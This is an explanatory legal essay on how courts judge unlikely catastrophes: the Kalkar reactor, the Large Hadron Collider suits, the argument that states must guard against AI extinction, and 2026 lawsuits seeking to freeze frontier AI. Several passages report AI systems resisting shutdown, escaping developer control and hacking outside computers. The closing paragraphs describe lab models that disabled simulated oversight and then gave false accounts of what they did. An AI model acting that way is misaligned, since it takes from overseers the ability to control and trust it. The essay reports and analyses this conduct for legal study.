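A government can also wait for judges to retire, then appoint less sympathetic ones or leave the seats empty. South Korea's rule that six justices must agree makes its court especially vulnerable to vacancies. In December 2024, when only six of the nine seats were filled, the acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint three justices the assembly had chosen. The dispute was about Yoon's impeachment, not climate policy. But with only six justices, a single dissent could have defeated any constitutional complaint, including one about the climate.

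Fixed terms and appointments that require a broad majority make this route harder. In the same month, Germany wrote the basic structure of its Constitutional Court into the constitution, including the number of judges and their 12-year terms, so that a simple majority in parliament can no longer change them. This protects the court against a hostile government, but later judges, appointed in the normal way, could still interpret the constitution differently from *Neubauer*.

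## Reactors and particle colliders: how courts have judged unlikely technological catastrophes

Most governments that lost climate cases had accepted the science. Claimants have found it harder to win cases about technological disasters that have never happened and that most experts consider extremely unlikely. Germany's Constitutional Court has set out in some detail what a state must do about such disasters, first in a case about a nuclear reactor and later in one about a particle collider.

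### The Kalkar reactor

On 18 December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a nearby farm sued to have the permit revoked and lost in the first court, but the state's higher administrative court thought that parliament should have set more specific rules for this kind of reactor. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) summarises that court's reasoning and reports that it considered the law unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed fast breeders. The court referred the question to the Constitutional Court, which upheld the law on 8 August 1978.

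In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament must make the crucial decisions in fundamental matters itself. These include whether to allow nuclear power, because it has far-reaching effects on people's freedom and living conditions. The court found that parliament had made this decision by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which also covered fast breeder reactors. In *Neubauer*, the court similarly objected to parliament leaving emission limits to ministers.

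The Act allowed officials to license a reactor only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court defended this vague wording because a law based on the rules most engineers already accept falls behind new discoveries, and rigid limits would have made people less safe as knowledge advanced. A standard based on current science changes as the science does, which the judges called "dynamic protection" of fundamental rights. Such wording is useful for a safety duty that should outlast a government, because later officials have to apply new findings even without a new vote in parliament.

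The constitution may also oblige parliament to reconsider its original decision if unforeseen developments call it into question. Where there are reasonable doubts about safety, all branches of the state must make every effort to recognise dangers in time. But the court left it to the "responsible political organs" to judge whether a danger had become probable enough to require action, so the duty is hard to enforce against a parliament that looks for danger and decides there is none.

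The judges did not require absolute safety, but they held that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and that the worse the consequences would be, the lower it must be. The remaining possibility of an accident, which nobody can disprove but which can be excluded as a matter of practical reason, is called residual risk. Everyone has to bear this risk, since a state that insisted on certainty could hardly license any technology. The court set no numerical limit and left it to the executive to decide which risks were acceptable.

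The reactor's builders finished it in 1985 after years of political obstruction. Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* recounts that the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had by then turned against nuclear power. The reactor never went into operation because politicians ended the project, which the court had allowed.

### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

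CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. According to some theories, the collisions might create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any that formed to evaporate immediately, but a few critics feared that one might survive and gradually consume the Earth.

Besides evaporation, the official safety case relied on cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. KIT, a technical university in Karlsruhe, estimates that it would take about a million experiments like the collider's to produce as many collisions as nature has already caused on Earth. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo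 Mangano therefore pointed to eight white dwarfs, stars dense enough to trap a black hole made by a cosmic ray. If such black holes could destroy a star, these white dwarfs should no longer exist.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes the attempts to stop the collider in court. CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from lawsuits there, and a Swiss court dismissed a case against it for this reason in 2008. Other opponents tried to sue governments that supported the project.

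One group, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the collider's launch, planned for 10 September 2008. Johnson lists the application, number 41028/08, as a case against Austria, a member of CERN. The court refused on 29 August in a brief email that gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. An unexplained refusal to intervene urgently is poor evidence of what the judges think about unlikely catastrophes. Physics World later reported that no lawsuit against the collider had produced a decision on the merits.

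#### *Sancho v Department of Energy*

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in a federal court in Hawaii in March 2008, without a lawyer. They said the collider might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, a magnetic monopole that would set off a runaway reaction, or a "strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that would convert the whole planet into the same material. They argued that the US government first had to study the environmental effects, as federal law requires for any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment.

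In September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al.*, finding no major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the collider's construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. The plaintiffs also invoked Europe's precautionary principle, but she held that it was not part of American law. Gillmor took the plaintiffs seriously and wrote that this "extremely complex debate" concerned more people than just physicists, but she thought it should be settled through politics.

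According to Tan, an editor at a University of Michigan law journal, the government had also argued that Sancho had no injury of his own because the collider could affect him only by destroying the entire world. The *Juliana* majority later made much the same argument in response to the asteroid dissent.

The appeals court ruled more narrowly. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges held that Wagner had no standing because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm". They added that the US government did not control CERN, so an American environmental study would have had no effect on the collider. That second reason would have defeated the claim even if the danger had been real. The ruling is not binding precedent.

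### Why a tiny probability causes so much trouble

American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution is reasonable by comparing its cost with the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied this kind of reasoning to an earlier collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, in a calculation that Johnson sets out. Critics feared that the collider might create strangelets.

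Posner estimated that the collider would bring benefits of $2.1 billion over ten years and cost $1.7 billion, a gain of $400 million before counting any risk. He valued the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of it each year, or about 1 in a million over ten years. The expected loss over ten years is therefore $500 million, which turns the gain into a net loss of $100 million.

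The answer depends heavily on the probability, even if all the other figures stay the same:

| Chance of extinction over ten years | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $50 million | $350 million gain |
| 1 in 1 million (Posner's assumption) | $500 million | $100 million loss |
| 1 in 50,000 | $10 billion | $9.6 billion loss |

The last row uses an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe that physicists reviewing the Brookhaven collider gave under their most conservative assumptions. No experiment had measured the true probability, yet it determines whether the project looks like a good or a terrible investment.

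The value of the loss is just as uncertain. Posner started from $50,000 for each living person and doubled the total to allow for future lives. Johnson instead tried counting everyone who might live during the five billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and arrived at almost $4 septillion ($4 × 10²⁴). At that value, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction has an expected cost of nearly $4 trillion. A judge who gave future people full weight in this way would have to stop almost any project that somebody had linked to human extinction.

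The same calculation can support the opposite result. The physicist Stephen Hawking called the collider "vital" to keeping humanity from stagnating and eventually dying out. If there were a one-in-a-trillion chance that he was right, the expected loss from stopping the collider would be enormous too. Courts therefore have good reason to ask whether a harm is likely enough to take seriously before they consider how large it would be.

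### When the experts work in the field on trial

Judges usually rely on expert witnesses to answer that question. In the collider case, almost everyone qualified to testify had a stake in the result. Johnson describes the experts as "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and critics who believed their own warnings thought they were about to die.

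The usual American tests for expert evidence do not help much either. One is whether a theory can be tested, but the only decisive test of the critics' theory would destroy the Earth if they were right. Another is whether other scientists accept the theory. That favours CERN, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that the scientific community had misjudged the risk of its own experiment.

Johnson therefore suggests that judges assess how the scientists reached their conclusion, even if they cannot check the physics. He proposes four lines of inquiry:

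- **The theory:** Judges should be wary if the safety argument keeps changing. In 1999 physicists said colliders would be too weak to create black holes, and two years later others showed that the new collider might create them if space has extra dimensions. CERN's experts then relied on evaporation, but by 2008 they no longer wanted the safety case to depend on it.
- **The work:** Careful scientists still make mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked a reaction. The Brookhaven reviewers originally described a risk of up to 1 in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", until the physicist Adrian Kent criticised their reasoning.
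- **The group:** A close-knit community may discourage doubt. When CERN's John Ellis asked an audience who believed that microscopic black holes would be stable, he joked that he was holding a laser.
- **The incentives:** Judges should ask who would lose money, status or a career if the answer were unfavourable, as they would if a drug company vouched for its own product.

The second line of inquiry draws on work by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. They point out that an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

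P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

When an expert puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, the added risk from the expert's analysis being wrong can easily be larger, because people make mistakes far more often than once in a billion times. But a flaw in a safety paper does not make disaster likely. A judge would still have to estimate the danger if the paper is wrong, and could not get that estimate from studying the scientists' careers.

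Johnson's method seems most useful for deciding how far to trust an official assurance. Unlike outside critics, a court can order a laboratory to disclose internal emails and can question its staff under oath. The method is much less suitable for showing that a danger exists, since every large laboratory has deadlines and people with careers to protect. If those pressures were enough for an injunction, opponents could stop any project too complicated for a judge to understand. Johnson acknowledges this problem and takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the collider, although he thought CERN came out of his preliminary review rather badly. Johnson (2022) still maintained in a later book proposal, *The Black Hole Case*, that protecting people from such experiments is the law's job.

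### What the German court required

The woman who had sued CERN in Switzerland also sued the German government. She wanted Germany to use its membership of CERN to limit the collider to energies that older machines had reached, at least until experiments had disproved the danger. Two administrative courts refused to order this, and on 18 February 2010 a chamber of the Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint.

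The legal standard was surprisingly favourable to her. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) held that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could have apocalyptic consequences, current science must "practically exclude" them. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible route to catastrophe, or at least cannot fully rule one out, the state must take precautions and stop contributing to the risk itself. The court treated uncertain evidence similarly in *Neubauer*.

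The complainant lost because she had not shown a danger. She was "unable to give a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen, according to the translation in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). She had relied partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even outlined. The judges also objected to predictions that are invented for one experiment and that nobody can test independently, because accepting them would let opponents block any research by devising a suitable catastrophe.

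The court held that she had to explain how the harm could come about, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth. It contrasted her case with the reactor cases, in which everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and argued only about whether engineers could contain it. The same contrast limits the American precedent that Johnson relies on most. In 1946 a federal appeals court sided with a Kentucky railway that wanted to stop a coal company from mining in a way that might send a landslide onto a passing train. The judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But everyone knew that undermined hillsides can slide, and the lower court had found some slipping probable.

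The government had duties in the collider case too. It had to exhaust the available sources of knowledge, obtain an expert analysis of the risk and consider every tenable scientific view, though it did not have to follow each one. The Bundestag's research service had also examined the black hole question in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008). Once the government had assessed the risk responsibly, the judges would not replace its assessment with their own. They noted that even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most other scientists considered those models refuted.

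This approach filters out baseless warnings well, but it gives little protection if a whole field overlooks the same danger. The German Federal Constitutional Court did not ask, as Johnson would have, whether the physicists who dismissed the danger were independent of CERN. Evidence of bias could still strengthen a claim by showing that the government had not really considered the opposing view. The court also left open whether the state's duty to protect people covers a danger created by an international organisation that Germany belongs to.

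A stronger case, including one about AI, would need a specific account of how the technology could cause the disaster. The account would have to be consistent with accepted knowledge, and other specialists would have to be able to check it. It would also have to identify where the official safety assessment goes wrong. In the collider case, that meant explaining why white dwarfs have survived cosmic-ray collisions at least as energetic as the collider's.

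## The argument that states must already guard against AI catastrophe, and the first suit to halt frontier AI

No known court has decided whether a state must protect people from an AI catastrophe. Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong think international law already requires it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, argue in four steps:

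1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but they generally accept that the chance is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
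4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

### A risk above zero

The professors describe two ways AI could go wrong. People might lose control of a system more intelligent than they are, or build one whose goals differ from their own. People might survive either failure alone, because they could correct a badly designed system that they still controlled, and a system beyond their control might still behave well. Both together could be fatal, and humanity might have only one chance to get it right. The article relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a highly intelligent system with almost any goal would try to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal.

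To show that experts take this seriously, the article cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers. Over a third of them thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues add that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but their footnote also cites a separate survey, so they may have merged two groups.

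The argument requires a danger serious and plausible enough to matter legally. A risk above zero is hard to deny, but it is not enough. Nobody could prove that the Large Hadron Collider was perfectly safe, and the claims against it still failed. Bostrom's reasoning and the surveys are better support for such a danger than anything the collider's opponents had.

### Does precaution apply to AI?

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent ...". The reference to environmental degradation is a problem for anyone who wants to apply it to AI.

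Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now applies beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology include it, as does a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety. EU judges have extended it to public health and consumer safety. Druzin and colleagues also point out that international environmental law began largely as a way to protect people. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, for example, warned that humanity's power to transform its surroundings could do "incalculable harm to human beings" if used heedlessly.

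The article's own footnotes include some of the contrary evidence. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges said that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that under general international law it applies only to the environment.

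These sources are fairly old, and international courts have since become more willing to apply the principle. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take a precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the ocean. But that ruling and the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion were also about the environment. Where the principle covers food or medicines, it is mostly because states wrote it into a treaty or EU law required it.

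States have not done the same for the risk of extinction from AI. The closest text is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. It obliges each party to assess whether to impose a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties are obliged only to consider such measures, and the convention does not specifically mention extinction.

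### A duty to act, or only permission?

Lawyers also disagree about what the precautionary principle requires where it does apply. There are at least three versions:

| Version | What it would mean for AI | Support in international law |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A state may restrict AI before anyone has proved the danger. | Strong, especially in trade disputes |
| Duty to act | A state must take reasonable steps against a plausible danger. | Good for the environment, disputed elsewhere |
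| Reversed burden of proof | Developers must prove that a system is safe before they release it. | Weak |

The weak version, which only gives governments permission to regulate, mainly protects those that want to. In an asbestos dispute, for example, the WTO's appeal judges held that a country may base its health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A country that banned a foreign AI model as too dangerous could use the same reasoning to defend the ban. The weak version doesn't help citizens whose government refuses to regulate.

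The argument therefore needs the strong version, a duty to act. The best authority for it is a 2011 opinion by the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal, on states that sponsor companies to explore the deep ocean floor. The chamber held that these states must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, even when the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The AI problem is quite similar, because in both cases private companies carry out the activity and the state has to supervise them.

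The Rio Declaration supports the argument less than it appears to, because it only stops a state from using uncertainty as its reason for waiting. A government could accept that AI might be catastrophic and still say that regulation would cost too much or let a rival country take the lead. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact meaning is unclear, and cite the judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, who wrote that it could "potentially" be understood as an obligation.

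They also like the idea of reversing the burden of proof, because developers know their own systems best. A judge of the International Court of Justice made a similar point in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests. But the court as a whole held in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River, that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. The authors acknowledge that the reversal lacks sufficient international support, and their main conclusion does not depend on it.

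### What the right to life adds

Even if precaution is a duty, a claimant needs somewhere to enforce it. The article turns to human rights law partly because courts and committees already hear complaints under it. The right to life appears in the European and American conventions on human rights and in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. The authors argue that the right is also customary law, which binds countries outside these treaties.

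The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, are among the hardest to hold to the duty. Neither lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the Covenant. The United States ratified the Covenant but declared that people cannot rely on it directly in American courts, and China has signed it without ratifying it. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is easier to hold to account because it is a party to the European Convention.

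#### Private developers

Human rights treaties bind states, while companies build most of the leading AI systems. The UN's principles on businesses' responsibility to respect human rights are not legally binding. If the right to life only prohibited governments from killing people, it would have little effect on these companies.

This is the strongest part of the article, because courts have long held that states must also control dangerous private activities. Under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, a state must regulate how such an activity is licensed, set up, operated and supervised, and make those involved take practical safety measures. The duty applies regardless of who or what causes the danger, including natural disasters and disease, so it could also cover an AI system that no human controls.

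#### "Real and immediate" risk

The European test of a real and immediate risk is harder to satisfy. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights applied it to police protection of particular people. A year earlier, the court had ruled against people living near a Swiss nuclear power station who objected to its new licence, because they had not shown that the station put them in specific, grave and imminent danger.

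Druzin and colleagues call this the restrictive approach and argue that human rights law has moved beyond it for dangers to society at large. They rely mainly on General Comment 36, in which the Human Rights Committee explains the right to life. According to the committee, states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can violate the right even if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, said that ignoring the causes of a threat would be like closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Druzin and colleagues also cite European judgments about a reservoir and the Turkish landfill discussed in *Urgenda*, where the state had to act before any disaster happened.

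This argument has two problems. First, General Comment 36 endorses a precautionary approach specifically for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. Second, a reservoir can clearly flood a town, so the uncertainty in that case was about whether and when it would. By the authors' own account, scientists disagree about whether the AI threat exists at all. The Dutch Supreme Court extended "immediate" to cover harm decades away in *Urgenda*, but the state there had accepted that the danger was real.

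The article cites *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent, but the case is weaker support for this than it appears. Islanders from the Torres Strait complained about sea level rise that threatened their homes within 10 to 15 years. The committee's majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. The islanders won on their rights to family life and to their culture. A government accused of neglecting AI risk would probably argue that it also has time, and a claimant would have to show why waiting could make the harm impossible to prevent.

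#### People in other countries

An AI catastrophe would cross borders, so the article also claims that a state must protect people abroad from threats that start on its territory. It says this principle "clearly" applies to AI, and cites the Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court's Opinion 23. "Clearly" is too strong, because the European Court of Human Rights rejected the same idea in 2024, when it dismissed the Portuguese youths' claims against 32 foreign governments.

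A duty to cooperate may be more realistic. In 2001 Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, and the law of the sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the plant's risks. A similar duty for AI could require governments to tell each other about dangerous capabilities or accidents, but it would not require them to stop a project.

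#### What a state would have to do

If all of this holds, states must continuously assess the risks of AI and pass laws that deter people from endangering lives. They must also investigate accidents and punish those responsible. They otherwise keep a lot of discretion, and the paper leaves the form of regulation to later work. A government with even a modest AI safety law could argue that it had complied.

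Purely voluntary arrangements would be harder to defend. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for them to commission outside safety checks but sets no penalty for companies that don't, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

The article presents all this as existing law. It is more convincing as a proposal for how the law could develop, because it combines a precautionary duty that courts have applied mainly to the environment with a duty to protect life that they have applied mainly to recognised dangers. A judge could reasonably combine the two duties, but none has yet done so for AI.

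### The cost of giving up AI's benefits

The most common objection is that precaution ignores what people would lose, and the article discusses two versions of it. The legal scholar John McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because the benefits are certain and large while experts do not agree that the danger exists. He would wait until regulators know more. In a 2019 paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that precautionary rules, driven by exaggerated fears, would hold back economic growth and social progress.

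Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which is different from weighing costs against benefits. A cost-effective policy reaches a given level of safety as cheaply as possible. For AI, that might mean inspecting a few very large data centres instead of licensing every programmer. Cost-benefit analysis is used to decide whether that level of safety is worth paying for.

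They also answer the critics with one of the critics' own main authorities. McGinnis draws on *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong precaution is paralysing because both acting and not acting carry risks. But Sunstein made an exception for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. For these, he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators should leave a large margin of safety and need less evidence before they act.

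The reply works against anyone who cites Sunstein as an opponent of all precaution. It is weaker as a legal argument, since Sunstein was advising regulators on good policy, not describing what international law requires. It may also be unnecessary, because if the chance of extinction were 10%, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already favour strict regulation. The exception matters only if the probability is unknown or very small, and in that case the problems with the estimates in Posner's collider calculation would arise here too.

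McGinnis's advice to wait is reasonable if a dangerous technology shows clear warning signs while people can still stop it. Small island states received the same advice in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN answered that they could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." For AI, whether waiting is reasonable depends on how suddenly people could lose control, which experts also dispute.

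A harder version of the objection is based on the right to life. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect that right, for example by containing disease outbreaks. If AI can help cure a fatal illness, a long pause in its development will also cause deaths. States would still have a duty to prevent extinction, since a cure that arrives ten years late still helps everyone born afterwards, but they would have a good reason to prefer narrow safety rules to a general halt.

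A broad right to protection from catastrophe could also be used to block useful projects. A competitor, or a neighbour who dislikes a new data centre, could sue to stop a project by alleging that it might cause a disaster. The German judges in the collider case foresaw this, and a court that accepted the Hong Kong professors' argument would need a similar way to filter out such claims.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

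Other opponents of AI development have sued the companies directly. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against five leading developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The plaintiffs want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than the best one each had on the day of the complaint. They also want the judge to bar the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones without human control, EconoTimes reports.

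The nonprofits' suit was not the first attempt to use the courts to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. The states want conditions on OpenAI alone, while the nonprofits want to freeze AI capabilities at five companies.

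#### What the nonprofits claim

The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
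- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with a community's health or its use of property. The hacking claim looks the easiest to fit into existing law because breaking into computers is already illegal. It is less obvious which law forbids a company from building a more capable model, so that part of the case may depend on the nuisance theory. Judges can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they usually want plaintiffs to show that the harm is likely.

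As evidence, the nonprofits cite several recent incidents in which AI agents, without human direction, broke into or tried to break into outside computer systems. They also quote the defendants' leaders at length. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

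Quoting the defendants is a sensible strategy. The Dutch state's own statements about climate change similarly helped Urgenda, and a company will find it awkward to dismiss a danger that its chief executive describes in interviews. But an executive's guess about the future does not prove a legal nuisance, and the companies can answer that they study these risks to reduce them.

The plaintiffs also have a way around the standing problem that ended *Juliana*. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time and other resources to respond. The nonprofits say AI risks forced them to do this, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They therefore claim an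 injury they have already suffered, even though the catastrophe they fear would affect everybody.

The remedy may be the harder part. An order to stop is simpler than the national energy plan that the *Juliana* plaintiffs wanted, but the judge would have to decide what counts as "more capable". A new model may be better only at mathematics, or it may do the same work at a tenth of the cost. Someone would have to check each new system while the order lasted.

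Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. By mid-November, none of the companies had filed a response in court, and no judge had ruled on any of the claims.

#### Why a win would not bind the state

Even a complete victory would not establish that a state must guard against AI catastrophe, because the Unfair Competition Law regulates businesses and neither California nor the federal government is a defendant. The order would bind five developers and leave every other company, including those in China, free to overtake them. It would also rest on an ordinary statute that California's legislature could amend and Congress could override, much as New Zealand's parliament ended Michael Smith's climate case against seven companies.

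A trial could still help someone who later sues a government, because internal documents and sworn testimony would be better evidence of the danger than interviews.

In another lawsuit, in September 2026, subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs say made their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A developer that wants to slow down with its rivals therefore has a legal reason to prefer a public rule to a private agreement, but neither lawsuit asks a court to order the government to write such a rule.

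## What a claim against a government over AI would have to show

The San Francisco nonprofits are suing companies, and Druzin and colleagues discuss the duties of states in general. A national court would have to decide whether a particular government had done too little about AI risk. No claimant in Europe is known to have asked a court to decide this, so the following case is hypothetical.

### A hypothetical lawsuit

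In a hypothetical case in 2027, 500 residents of a European country and an association that represents them sue their government over AI. The country belongs to the European Union (EU) and is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Its companies and hospitals use AI every day, but none of the leading developers has its headquarters there.

The claimants fear that someone might use AI to engineer a pandemic, or that AI systems might escape human control. They ask the court to declare that the state has failed to protect their lives and to order it to do more. All the claimants are alive today, so a victory would protect people not yet born only indirectly.

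Judges who followed *Urgenda* would take the claim through roughly these steps:

| Step in the Dutch reasoning | The hypothetical AI claim |
|---|---|
| An association may sue on behalf of residents | Likely met |
| The state knows of a real and immediate risk to them | Likely met for an engineered pandemic, doubtful for loss of control |
| The state has not taken reasonable and suitable measures | Doubtful |
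| The state has clearly done less than an accepted minimum | Missing as a number, doubtful as a procedure |
| The state is responsible for its own part of the danger | Doubtful |
| The burden on the state is not disproportionate | Likely met for modest duties, doubtful for strict ones |
| The order leaves the state free to choose its measures | Likely met |

Much depends on whether the risk is real and immediate. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad, 2019) held that a state that knows of such a risk must respond, though it has discretion over how. A Dutch court that was unsure whether this duty covers AI could ask the European Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion. The Supreme Court did not ask for one in *Urgenda* because it found the answer clear enough and both sides wanted a judgment before the end of 2019. It would have a much better reason to ask in an AI case.

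### Would judges accept that the danger is real?

The Dutch state had accepted the science of climate change. A government sued over AI would probably concede less, so the claimants would need something like the IPCC's climate reports. One candidate is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by Germany, the Netherlands and many other countries. The other is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025.

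The United Nations panel and Bengio and colleagues both support the claimants up to a point. The panel warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio and colleagues say that the likelihood of losing control of AI is uncertain but the harm could be extreme. They report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that people monitoring it will notice dangerous behaviour in time.

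Neither document carries as much legal weight as an IPCC report. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and climate conferences have endorsed its figures. The governments' nominees to the AI safety report gave only technical feedback, and the members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity. A government could therefore say that it had never accepted the findings. It could also point out that the two groups are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

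The government's own words may be more useful. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, Germany, the Netherlands and other countries recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The declaration resembles the Dutch environment minister's 2009 letter about emissions, but the declaration contains no figure. British claimants would have an even better quotation. Druzin and colleagues report that the deputy prime minister told the UN in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

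Some more recent official statements are vaguer. In forewords to the 2026 safety report, a British minister wrote about trust and growth without mentioning catastrophe, and an Indian minister wrote that systems for managing the risks were still immature.

Developers' actions are better evidence of the risk than their executives' statements in interviews. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Companies rarely restrict their own products over a danger they do not believe is real. Surveys of researchers are less useful because they show that the worry is widespread, but a judge cannot derive a probability from opinions.

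#### Explaining how the disaster would happen

In the collider case, the German Constitutional Court wanted a coherent account of how the harm would come about. Such an account is fairly easy to give for an engineered pandemic. Everyone knows that a virus can kill millions of people, so the parties would argue only about how much AI helps someone make one. A claim about this risk would therefore be closer to the reactor cases than to the collider case.

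Loss of control is harder to explain. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to something important, such as cloud computing or a power grid. Researchers have seen early signs of the first two in laboratories. Models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about what they had done.

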